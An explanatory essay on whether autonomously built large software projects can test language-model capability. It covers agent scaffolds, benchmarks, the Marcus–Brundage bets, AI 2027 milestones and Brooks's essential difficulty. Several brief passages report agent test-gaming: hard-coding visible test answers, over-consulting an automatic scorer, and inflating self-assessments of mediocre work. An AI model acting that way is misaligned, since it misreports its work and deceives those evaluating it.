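# Building large software without supervision as a test of what language models can do

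## What counts as a large software project, and as doing it alone

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Much of that text was computer code, so the models can write code as well as prose. Since 2022, sceptics and forecasters have proposed testing how capable these models are by having them build a large piece of software with no human help. This raises two questions, whether models can do it and, if they can, what that would show about their abilities outside software. People can easily argue about the second question while appearing to argue about the first, partly because "large" and "no human help" can each mean several things.

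### From a model to an agent

By itself, a model only produces text. It cannot save a file or check whether the program it has just written runs. Engineers therefore give it tools, which are ordinary programs that it can start by writing a request in an agreed format. If the model requests a test run, for example, other software runs the tests and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, perhaps to edit a file. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or something stops it.

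A model running in a loop like this is an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives nearly the same definition in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*: "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The programmer Willison adds that the loop has a goal. He thinks of coding agents as brute-force tools that do best when someone can reduce the problem to a clear goal and a set of tools for working towards it.

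The main constraint on an agent is its context window, the amount of text that the model can take into account at one time. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window has to hold the whole conversation, including every file the agent has read and the output of every command, and Anthropic warns users of its coding agent that it fills up fast. Performance gets worse well before the window is full, partly because the model relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Models have also had less training on long texts, because most of the texts in their training data were short.

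A job that lasts days will not fit in a model's context window. Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens fills up, and that each new session starts blank. Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software team that works in shifts and whose members remember nothing of the previous shift.

Engineers have found a few ways to cope with this. One is compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far once the window is nearly full, then continues in a fresh window that starts from the summary. The summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter later. Another is to have the agent keep notes in files. AI Engineer (2026) describes a typical set: a list of features showing whether each one passes its tests, a progress file, a start-up script, and a repository that stores the history of every change. A third is to give parts of the job to other agents,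 each with its own window, which send back only a short summary.

The scaffold is the program around the model that does this restarting, storing and dividing up. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead, and confusion over the two words prompted Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A scaffold can be tiny. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Carlini used a loop of a few lines that restarted the model with the same instructions whenever it stopped. Sixteen agents ran in parallel, and each claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder so that no other agent would take it.

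More elaborate scaffolds can greatly change the result. An engineer at Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request, for a program for making retro video games, to a single agent and to a scaffold with three agents: one to plan, one to write the code, and one to test and criticise the result. The single agent's program looked fine, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the scaffold together. A stronger model may also need less scaffolding. When one came out, the engineer could remove the part of the scaffold that had divided the work into short stages, because the model now managed without it.

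### Four measures of size

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count, but the count may not reflect effort at all. In 1982, managers at Apple wanted weekly line counts from their programmers. Bill Atkinson reported minus 2,000 for a week he had spent making a set of graphics routines six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter.

Human working time, meaning how long skilled people would need for the same job, is closer to what most people mean when they call a project large, but it is hard to estimate. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Working time also depends heavily on who does the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West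 and colleagues, 2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's regular maintainers to make the same fixes. The maintainers remembered earlier bugs and knew what their organisation cared about. A model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, is also measured in human working time, so it too depends on which people are used for comparison.

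A project's size also depends on how many of its parts rely on one another. A collection of two hundred unit converters could have as many lines of code as a small operating system and take as many weeks to write, but a mistake in one converter wouldn't affect the others. Carlini's agents encountered both situations while building a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run). While hundreds of separate tests were failing, sixteen agents could each fix a different problem. When the remaining goal was to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which works as a whole or not at all, every agent ran into the same bug and overwrote the others' repairs. Later, some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked separately.

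Of the measures of a large project, years of upkeep are the hardest to include in a demonstration. The first version of the Linux kernel, released in 1991, had about 10,000 lines, fewer than the biology toolkit, and would not have counted as a large project by any measure at the time. By 2015 the kernel had about 20 million lines.

Someone who announces that an agent has written 100,000 lines of code has specified only one of four quantities, the one an agent can inflate most easily.

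### The stages that tests include

Writing the code is only one stage of software work. Someone first has to find out what the users want and design the program, which means deciding what its parts are and how they fit together. Once the code is written, someone has to test it, release it and maintain it for as long as anyone uses the program.

Most tests of language models on software concentrate on writing code. *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts 178 benchmarks by stage of development. About 61% deal with writing code, 5% with working out what the software should do, and 3% with design. Release has no separate category. The paper lists 27 maintenance benchmarks, but only three involve software that keeps changing. The typical one has a model fix a single bug in an unchanging copy of a program. *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the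 Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a broader test, which covers design, setting up the working environment, writing code and two kinds of testing. GPT-4 and the other models of the time failed it. Even this test starts after somebody has decided what the program is for and ends before anybody uses it.

Differences in how easily the work can be scored probably explain much of the imbalance. A computer can check in seconds whether code gives the right output, whereas several of the benchmarks for the early stages depend on people to read and score the results, which is slow and hard to repeat.

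### Where human help gets in

A person can help an agent through the specification, the verifier, the scaffold, or steering during the run. "Without supervision" usually means that nobody steered the agent, but a person can give as much help in the other three ways.

The specification defines what the software must do. It may be a sentence of prose, a published standard such as the documents that define internet protocols, or an existing program to imitate. MirrorCode uses an existing program. The agent must write a new program that behaves exactly like the original without seeing its source code, but it can run the original any number of times and has the documentation and some sample tests. Epoch AI describes this as a precise specification, and it is hard to think of a more complete one, since the agent can find out what the program should do by running the original. The agent decides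 how to build the new program. In the video-game experiment, at the other extreme, the specification was one sentence. The planning agent expanded it into a list of sixteen features, so the model made most of the decisions about what to build.

The verifier is whatever the agent, or the person grading it, uses to check that a piece of work is right. Usually this is a suite of tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. Carlini put most of the project's effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and concluded that a verifier has to be nearly perfect because an agent will otherwise solve the wrong problem. An agent that could see every test might store the right answers in a table. MirrorCode therefore grades partly on held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works. On average, these make up 34% of the tests.

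Bad verifiers also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review by software engineers of 138 tasks from a popular benchmark of bug fixes, all of which an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or task description of 59.4% of them. One task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some of those had the opposite fault, with tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

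When a project has no test suite, a model can check the work, but the checking still tends to depend on human judgement. The engineer who built the video-game scaffold found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. A separate critic agent did better, but only after the engineer had spent several rounds reading its logs, identifying verdicts they disagreed with and rewriting its instructions.

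A scaffold can contain knowledge about a particular project, such as a sensible order of work or a warning about a known problem. The less of this knowledge it contains, the more credit belongs to the model. The MirrorCode scaffold is the same for every program. It gives the agent a command line, a file editor, a way to run the visible tests, and compaction.

Steering is the simplest of the four to judge in MirrorCode, where Epoch AI reports a 19-day run, costing $2,600, in which no human intervened. Carlini's project is a harder case. When the sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug, Carlini wrote a new test system that compiled most of the files with an established compiler and only the rest with the agents' own. This separated the faults, so the agents could divide them up again. Although nobody told the agents what to type, a person had watched the work, diagnosed what was blocking it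 and changed the agents' environment in response. A strict definition of an autonomous run excludes this, because nobody may steer the agent, directly or indirectly, between the first instruction and the final result.

A model also gets help from other people if its training data contains a task's solution, or something close to it. This is called contamination. OpenAI compares it to giving students the exam questions and answers beforehand. They may not memorise them, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some of the benchmark's tasks. MirrorCode has a similar problem because most of its target programs are public. Epoch AI checked for signs that models had memorised the code, and found that agents rebuilt several programs without such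 signs and failed on some that had them. This is decent evidence that memory does not explain most of the results, though Epoch AI does not rule out that it contributes.

### An example: payroll for a bakery

Suppose a bakery with twelve staff wants a payroll program. The owner might type "work out everyone's pay each month" and leave the agent to find out the rules for overtime, sick pay, pensions and tax. Alternatively, the bakery's accountant might write thirty pages of rules first, or the agent might get the old payroll program with an instruction to match it to the penny. The agent finds out the requirements itself only in the first case.

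Three years of old payslips would make a good verifier for a payroll program, but if nobody in that time left mid-month while off sick, the program could pass every test and still underpay the first person who does. The scaffold might be off the shelf, or a consultant who has built payroll systems before might write it, knowing to have the agent settle the pension rules before the tax. In the second hour, the owner might glance at the screen and mention that overtime starts after 38 hours, not 40, and without that ten-second remark every payslip with overtime would be wrong.

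All of these runs could end in the same few thousand lines of code, so someone who saw only the finished program could not tell which run had produced it, or how much the model drew on payroll programs that other people had already published. The project is small in lines of code and weeks of work but not so small in upkeep, because someone has to update the program whenever the tax rules change, for as long as the bakery stays open.

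### Threshold tests and benchmark scores

Many proposals about large software projects are threshold tests, such as "An agent builds a working web browser alone." A threshold test is a single pass-or-fail event that its proposer says would mark a change in kind. A benchmark score is instead the proportion of many tasks that a model completes, and it can rise a long way without any single event marking such a change. For example, the best models' scores on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, many of which were faulty, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

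In MirrorCode, an agent solves a task only if its program passes every test. Epoch AI averages these all-or-nothing results over 15 programs for its public ranking. The best versions of the biology toolkit passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an obscure case in a rarely needed command. Under the all-or-nothing rule they count as failures, although Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect.

Whether an agent must succeed once or repeatedly matters more than exactly where the line is drawn, because agents do not behave the same way on every run. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is under 6%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is almost 100%. Whether a model has ever completed a task depends only on the best attempt anyone has made,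 including unpublished ones. A business that wants to depend on an agent needs to know how likely it is to succeed many times in a row.

A score or a single success can help show whether models can do the work. Anyone who proposes a threshold test also makes a claim about what success would show. That claim needs a separate defence, with some reason to think that only a system with general ability could complete the project from the specification and tests it was given.

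## The tests people proposed: bets and predictions

The best-known threshold test for AI-written software came from a proposed bet. At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of the human mind, would probably exist by 2029. The next day the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. To make the bet checkable, he listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029.

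### Ten thousand lines without a bug

Marcus adapted the list from work with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Marcus predicted that AI would not be able to follow a film, answer questions about a novel or cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which were the tasks on the list that most people find easiest. He also expected it to fail the fourth task, which was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from either a description in ordinary language or conversations with a non-expert user. He added, "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count." A library is ready-made code that programmers reuse. The fifth task was to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

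Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five. Marcus thought nobody could claim to have achieved the "general" part of AGI with only one or two, so he never meant the software test to show general capability by itself. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three. Other experts soon joined the wager, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) put the pool at $500,000 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. A week after the offer, Musk had not replied.

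Marcus's main complaint about the AI of the time was that it did well on common situations, where data is plentiful, and badly on rare ones. Writing a long program is a sensible test for that weakness, since many of the bugs will be in situations the author did not think of. The rule about libraries presumably keeps an AI from passing by assembling other people's work.

But "reliably" and "bug-free" together set a very strict standard. Suppose every line has the same small, independent chance of containing a bug. A programmer would then have to average no more than about one bug per 14,400 lines to have an even chance of writing 10,000 lines without one, and no more than about one per 45,000 to succeed four times out of five. Few human programmers come anywhere near that. Marcus's own definition of AGI requires only "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence",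 so the software item sets a higher bar than the AGI it is supposed to help detect.

A judge also couldn't confirm that a system had passed, because testing can't rule out a bug that no test has triggered. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that code meets its specification, but only if someone has written the specification in a formal language, and Marcus's test starts from ordinary prose or conversation. With a non-expert user, such as the bakery owner who forgets to mention the overtime rule, it may not be clear what counts as a bug.

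These problems led to a rewritten version on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money and the price serves as a probability. The creator of Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* called the original standard "silly" and "untestable". Under the new rule, the AI's program must still be at least 10,000 lines long, and it must have no more bugs than a human's implementation. The creator didn't know what Marcus meant by the ban on gluing libraries together, so the new version drops it and lets the AI use libraries as much as programmers normally do. The AI may also ask follow-up questions and submit more than one attempt. It can pass by building typical projects, such as websites, even if it cannot write highly secure code or a compiler that produces very fast programs. In July 2025 the price was 80%.

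Because the test compares the AI with a human, someone could in principle run it by giving a programmer and an AI the same brief and counting the faults in both programs. This would be expensive, because it means paying for 10,000 lines of human code used only for comparison. Someone would also have to decide how many small bugs are as bad as one serious one, which the market's creator leaves to their own impression.

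### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus found a taker for a longer list on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invented events.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
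3. Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, on the same terms as in 2022.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
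8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI systems can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both men agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality. They described four of the tasks as things an ordinary adult might do, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. Going by the order of the list, software and legal briefs are the expert work, and a Nobel-calibre discovery is in the level above.

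The result won't settle whether AI can do the software task. Brundage can win if AI fails that task, provided it fails no more than one other. He can also lose if AI passes it easily, because at most seven tasks remain if no system can produce the prize-calibre books, screenplays or discoveries.

A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will judge the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if needed. It must decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which they suggest means about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The terms specify "little or no human involvement" for the three prize-calibre tasks, but not for the software task. In ten weeks an engineer could write a good test suite or a scaffold suited to the project, although the terms forbid a completely bespoke system for a single task.

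The mathematics task was also vaguely worded, but the two men fixed the wording after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. They added a footnote that requires an AI to convert proofs from 20 papers in different fields, all resting on mathematics already in formal libraries, and get all 20 right. The software task has no such footnote, and nobody has said how many programs the AI must write, who will choose them or how the panel will look for bugs.

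Forecasters initially favoured Marcus. In January 2025, 54 forecasters had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and together they gave him an 83% chance. The site also showed a 96% chance that AI would manage at least three of Marcus's five earlier proposals before 2030. The two figures are compatible because AI could do that without producing a prize-calibre work or any software.

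On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not go through the tasks one by one. He also counted what AI has solved, whereas the panel will have to judge what AI could do if someone spent the money. A strict enough reading of "reliably" and "bug-free" would leave the software task unsolved almost regardless of what agents build.

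People may also dispute what deserves the credit. According to the summary in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), Marcus argues that language models will not reach AGI without symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and structures, and that AI companies have quietly started using them, for instance in Anthropic's Claude Code. On that view, an agent that passed the software test could count in favour of the ordinary programming around the model. Brundage would still get the point, because the bet is about "AI systems" and does not require pure language models.

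### A game that fits on a page

In March 2025 Marcus used a much smaller example, a clone of the 1980 arcade game Pac-Man. The journalist Rich Pelley, writing for *The Guardian*, had asked seven people to build one with AI, and the attempts had gone badly. Marcus's *AI Coding Fantasy meets Pac-Man* presented this as an answer to claims that people who can't program would soon be able to build whatever software they liked. The rules of Pac-Man fit on a page, and the source code of one version is public. Marcus asked how anyone would use AI to build the next high-quality Zelda game a year later if it couldn't get Pac-Man right in 2025.

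Because the source code is public, the models may well have seen a solution, which makes the failure more significant and would have made a success less impressive. But the experiment tested seven people as well as their tools, and it is weak evidence of what an agent could do with a good test suite and several days to work.

Marcus also guessed that the tools of the time would struggle with 6502 assembly, the low-level language of that public version, because it has few libraries and few worked examples online. In October 2026 Willison described a project in which Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got games for the Nintendo Entertainment System running, very slowly, inside a language model called Qwen. The console's processor is closely related to the 6502. The programmer's instructions were casual (one included "Just for fun"), and the agent itself found a 15-year-old collection of tests for the processor.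 Imitating a chip is different from writing a large program for it, so this doesn't quite refute the guess. But the agent did have to get the behaviour of the chip's instructions right, and it could check its work against tests somebody else had written.

### Replacing the engineers

Forecasters who study how fast AI could speed up its own development are more interested in when AI could take over the coding at an AI company than in any particular program. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depends heavily on a milestone called the "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as a system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for every human research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing budget. Together, the agents would produce 900 times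 the output of the existing engineers, even if all of those engineers were as fast as the best.

The definition covers carrying out experiments but leaves out coming up with ideas and deciding what to work on. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the forecasting group FutureSearch objects that these are hard to separate, because engineers have to set priorities and communicate with teammates even when someone else has picked the project.

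Lifland and Jurkovic also describe a series of easier milestones on the way, worded much more exactly than the bets. In the first, an AI completes a wide variety of projects that each involve changing up to 10,000 lines of code and would take people about a month. It gets clear instructions and unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, and it must succeed 80% of the time at human cost and speed. In the next, it must change more than 20,000 lines in files that total more than 500,000 lines. After that, it gets no unit tests and only a vague description of what the project should deliver.

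The forecasters estimated how long each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's median was 3 months for AI to move to a huge codebase and 6 months for it to work without tests and clear instructions. FutureSearch's forecasters estimated 11 and 18 months, and Jurkovic estimated 3 months for each. So most of them thought an AI would find it harder to work without a verifier than to handle 25 times as much code, though Lifland's range for the harder step ran from under a month to almost four years. FutureSearch had good reason for caution, because in a benchmark of AI research tasks with an automatic scorer, agents had consulted the scorer 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about 3 times for human experts.

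By 2026 the group had replaced the superhuman coder with the "Automated Coder". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear which time horizon, measured in task length, corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite one did.

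Their attention has since moved beyond coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. An AI meets this threshold if a company would prefer it, working without people, to the world's best human researchers working without AI. This definition includes coming up with ideas, which the one for the superhuman coder left out.

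### A web browser

The most concrete proposal came from Willison (2026), a programmer who uses coding agents every day. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, he predicted in January 2026 that within three years someone would build a full web browser "mostly using AI assistance", and that this would not be surprising. A browser is one of the most complicated pieces of software he can imagine. He was answering sceptics who say language models are fine for toy projects but no use for large, serious ones.

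Willison also chose a browser because building one suits agents unusually well. Browser makers have conformance suites, large public collections of tests that check whether a program follows a published standard. He calls these suites "the cheat code". An agent can also test its browser on existing websites, which the browser has to display properly.

Two days after publishing the prediction, Willison gave a small example of how much tests can do. The programmer Drew Breunig had released a library for phrases such as "3 hours ago" that consisted of a careful specification and a set of conformance tests, with no code. Users give these to an agent, which writes the library in whatever programming language they want.

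When the company Cursor chose a browser as the test project for its own agents that same month, Willison wrote of his browser prediction that he "may have been off by three years". On 27 January he made a harder prediction for 2029, that a small team using AI would build a production-grade browser. Both versions allow people to steer the AI throughout, so neither requires an autonomous run. Willison also doesn't treat a success as evidence of general capability. He thinks agents are automating the step from a detailed specification to lines of code, and the more he works with them, the larger "everything else" in software engineering looks to him.

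### Which of these tests anyone could judge

The table compares the terms. "Not stated" means that the proposer left the matter open.

| Test | Size | Source of the specification | Verifier | Reliability demanded | Novelty demanded | Human help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to Musk, 2022 | Over 10,000 lines | Prose, or talk with a non-expert | Not stated | "Reliably", with no bugs | No gluing together of libraries | Not stated |
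| Ten-task bet, 2024 | Over 10,000 lines | Same as 2022 | Panel of judges | Same as 2022 | Same as 2022 | About ten person-weeks of effort |
| Prediction market on the 2022 item | At least 10,000 lines | Prose, with follow-up questions | Comparison with human code | No more bugs than a human's version | Typical projects are enough | Answers to the AI's questions |
| Pac-Man clone, 2025 | Small game | An existing game | People playing it | One working copy | None | Not stated |
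| First *AI 2027* milestone, 2025 | Up to 10,000 changed lines, about a month of human work | Clear instructions | Unit tests supplied | 80% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Superhuman coder, 2025 | All coding in AI research | The company's researchers | Not stated | Better than the best engineer on average speed | Ideation excluded | People choose the research |
| Browser, 2026 | Full web browser | Web standards and existing sites | Conformance suites and existing sites | One browser | None | Steering throughout |
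| Automated Coder, 2026 | All software engineering at an AI company | The company | The company's own preference | Enough to be worth more than all its engineers | Not stated | Not stated |

Of the tests of large projects, the browser and the first *AI 2027* milestone are the easiest to judge. Anyone can run a conformance suite on the browser and publish the score, although someone still has to decide what score counts as "full". For the milestone, somebody has to choose the projects, but the 80% figure is then easy to calculate. Only people inside an AI company could judge with much confidence whether a system is a superhuman coder. The Automated Coder is even harder to judge, because it depends on what a company would do if forced to make a choice it may never face.

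Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses the same difficulty. It suggests that employees of AI companies could settle some predictions about automation fairly easily, that others would be messier, and that outsiders might have to wait if companies do not release their strongest models quickly. The post's own forecast, which is relatively easy to check, is that by early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not on tasks that would take a full working day for a skilled research engineer with little background on the task.

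Marcus's software item can't be judged as written, but a footnote like the one for mathematics would fix most of the problem. Twenty people who don't work in AI could each describe a program they need. Testers who never see the agent at work could write held-out tests, and human programmers could build a few of the same programs to show how many bugs are normal. The test would also need a pass mark, say 16 of the 20 programs.

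Even with such a footnote, the test would not require new ideas. Twenty useful programs of 10,000 lines would probably resemble thousands that already exist. A ban on gluing libraries together stops an agent from importing existing code, but the agent could still write something very similar from what it learned in training. Of the ten tasks in the bet, only the Nobel-calibre one explicitly requires a discovery, and Marcus and Brundage listed it separately from software.

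## Why a large project might, or might not, reveal general capability

Most arguments for a software threshold test start from a theory about what language models lack. If a large project requires the missing ability, an agent that finishes one must have it. This reasoning holds only if there is no other way to finish the project and the ability is useful outside software.

### Memorised templates

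Thane Ruthenis, who does theoretical research on AI agents, set out one such theory in March 2025 in *A Bear Case*. Applied to a large codebase, it goes roughly like this:

1. A model solves problems by matching them to templates it memorised during training, so it does well only on problems close to ones in its training data.
2. As a project grows, an accurate picture of it becomes too complicated for any of those templates.
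3. An agent that relies on templates will therefore lose track of the goal at some point. More templates only postpone this.
4. So an agent that builds a huge codebase without losing track must be doing more than matching templates.

Ruthenis thought the agents of early 2025 already confirmed the third step, because they broke down once a codebase became complex enough. When a reader asked what would change his mind, he listed, among other things, agents that could produce "a massive codebase solving a novel problem without human handholding".

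Novelty is important, and it is the hardest part to check. Ruthenis believes people overrate models because they have a poor idea of which solutions are in the training data. That may be true, but it makes the first premise hard to refute, since after any success a sceptic can suppose the data contained something similar. Checks for memorised code, like Epoch AI's, only partly help, because a template could be more general than any particular piece of code. If the templates are general enough, matching them is hard to distinguish from understanding how software works.

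Ruthenis also argued that the need for elaborate scaffolds was evidence that models had no real ability to pursue goals. If they had, he thought, the crude agents of early 2023 would have brought it out. One reader replied that about a thousand worked examples had been enough to bring out long chains of reasoning that prompting alone had not produced, which suggests that a model can have an ability before anyone finds an easy way to bring it out.

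Even if the four steps are right, they don't establish general capability. Ruthenis himself says that a model can be excellent at one task and bad at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could do the second. We are impressed by someone who builds an operating system alone partly because such a person could probably learn to do many other difficult things. If abilities don't go together in models as they do in people, building an operating system is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities. Another reader made a related point by noting that computers mastered chess without general intelligence, which Douglas Hofstadter had once expected the game to require.

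A third reader, who shared many of Ruthenis's doubts, described a kind of long job that models might do well. In such a job, a capable newcomer, Bob, could take over from Alice at any moment after a quick look at her notes. The job could last for years without requiring anyone to understand much of it at once. This is a serious problem for the software test, because every new session of an agent starts as a newcomer like Bob. If an agent finishes a project in hundreds of sessions, the project must have been one that a series of such newcomers could do, however big it was.

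Ruthenis answered that a job may divide neatly in hindsight without seeming easy to divide to whoever is doing it, since someone still has to decide what the next worker needs to know. An autonomous run tests the skill of writing good notes if the agent writes its own.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, disagreed with Ruthenis in the same discussion. He expected companies to keep training models on longer and longer problems, and models to get steadily better at staying on track. Ruthenis predicted that this training would stop working beyond some length. The task lengths that METR measures have kept growing since then, which so far supports Kokotajlo's prediction.

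### A project and its parts

Steve Newman's reason for taking large projects seriously has less to do with how models work. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts, late 2025), he compares two projects from his career. In 2005 he and two friends spent about four months (roughly one person-year) on the first version of what became Google Docs. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they came up. The second was Scalyr, a company whose software searched huge volumes of server records to help engineers find faults. That project took ten years and about 100 person-years.

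Newman says he could not have built Scalyr with the skills he had in 2005. The system ran on thousands of servers, and engineers could never have kept up by fixing faults one at a time. They had to look over a month of incidents and find a single change that would prevent a whole category of them. When its largest customer left, the company needed months of discussion to decide that its real advantage was processing a lot of data quickly and cheaply, and then several years to rebuild around that.

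His argument has two premises. The first is that the parts of a project are connected. An engineer who finishes one part has learned something about the others, but an agent that loses its memory after each task has not. The second is that large projects require skills that small ones never do, such as noticing that one's approach has stopped working. If both premises are true, an agent could succeed at a thousand small tasks and still fail at a large project, so success at the large project would be new information about what the agent can do.

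Some forecasters reject the second premise. Newman quotes one who thinks that an AI able to plan, divide up work and correct its mistakes will get through longer projects quickly, because they mostly need the same skills again. Newman's own experience is evidence against this, but it consists of two projects that differed in more than size. Scalyr's staff had to work out what to build while customers came and went. An agent copying Scalyr's finished software would have to build an equally large system, but it would avoid the lost customer, the change of strategy and the work the company threw away. So 100 person-years of original development may need skills that copying an equally large system doesn't.

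Newman thinks software engineering won't be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years. When he wrote this, the best models completed tasks of about two hours half the time, so task length would have to double about 16 more times. If each doubling took seven months, models would reach 100 person-years around the start of 2035. If each took four months, they would reach it in the early 2030s. He warned against taking either date very seriously.

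### Essential and accidental difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet*, written in the 1980s, Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of programming into accidental and essential ones. This distinction helps separate the size of a project from its difficulty. Accidental difficulties come from the tools that programmers happen to have. Keeping track of a computer's memory by hand is an example, since many programming languages now do it automatically. Essential difficulties come from the software itself. Somebody has to work out exactly what it should do and how its concepts fit together, and then test whether they got that right. B-List's *Let's talk about LLMs*, an April 2026 essay by a working programmer, quotes Brooks at length and applies his distinction to AI.

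Brooks used this to set a limit on what better tools could achieve. If a share *a* of the work is accidental, a tool that removes all of it makes the project 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, so a tenfold gain is possible only if *a* is at least nine-tenths. He also advised managers to allow only about a sixth of a project's time for coding. On that schedule, writing the code instantly would make the project only 1.2 times as fast. The programmer behind B-List spends most of the working day finding out what people want and turning it into a specification, and doubts that removing every remaining accidental difficulty would even double productivity in mature fields.

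If Brooks was right, an agent that takes a project from a vague wish to working software has done more than write code quickly. But whoever supplies a full specification and a good test suite has already done much of the essential work. In the bakery example, the accountant who writes thirty pages of payroll rules has done most of it. The agent still has to design the program's internal structure, which Brooks also counted as essential, so even a strict reimplementation requires some conceptual work.

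Brooks also discussed programs that write programs from a specification. He quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who said that "automatic programming" had always been a polite name for programming in a higher-level language. That description fits the accountant's thirty pages fairly well, but it fits the owner's single sentence less well, because that sentence leaves the agent to work out most of the rules.

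### How small errors add up

A large project gives an agent many chances to make a mistake. If a project takes 10,000 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will make ten errors on average, and the chance that it makes none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

Now suppose that checks catch and repair 99.9% of those errors. A lasting error then occurs only once in a million steps, and the chance of finishing without one is about 99%. The result depends heavily on how good the checks are:

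| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing 10,000 steps with no lasting error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005% |
| 19% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

This calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that each has the same chance of going wrong, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that a single lasting error ruins the project, that checks work as well at the end as at the beginning, and that a repair never breaks anything else. Assuming that a single lasting error ruins the project is too strict, since most useful software has bugs, but assuming that errors are independent can be too generous.

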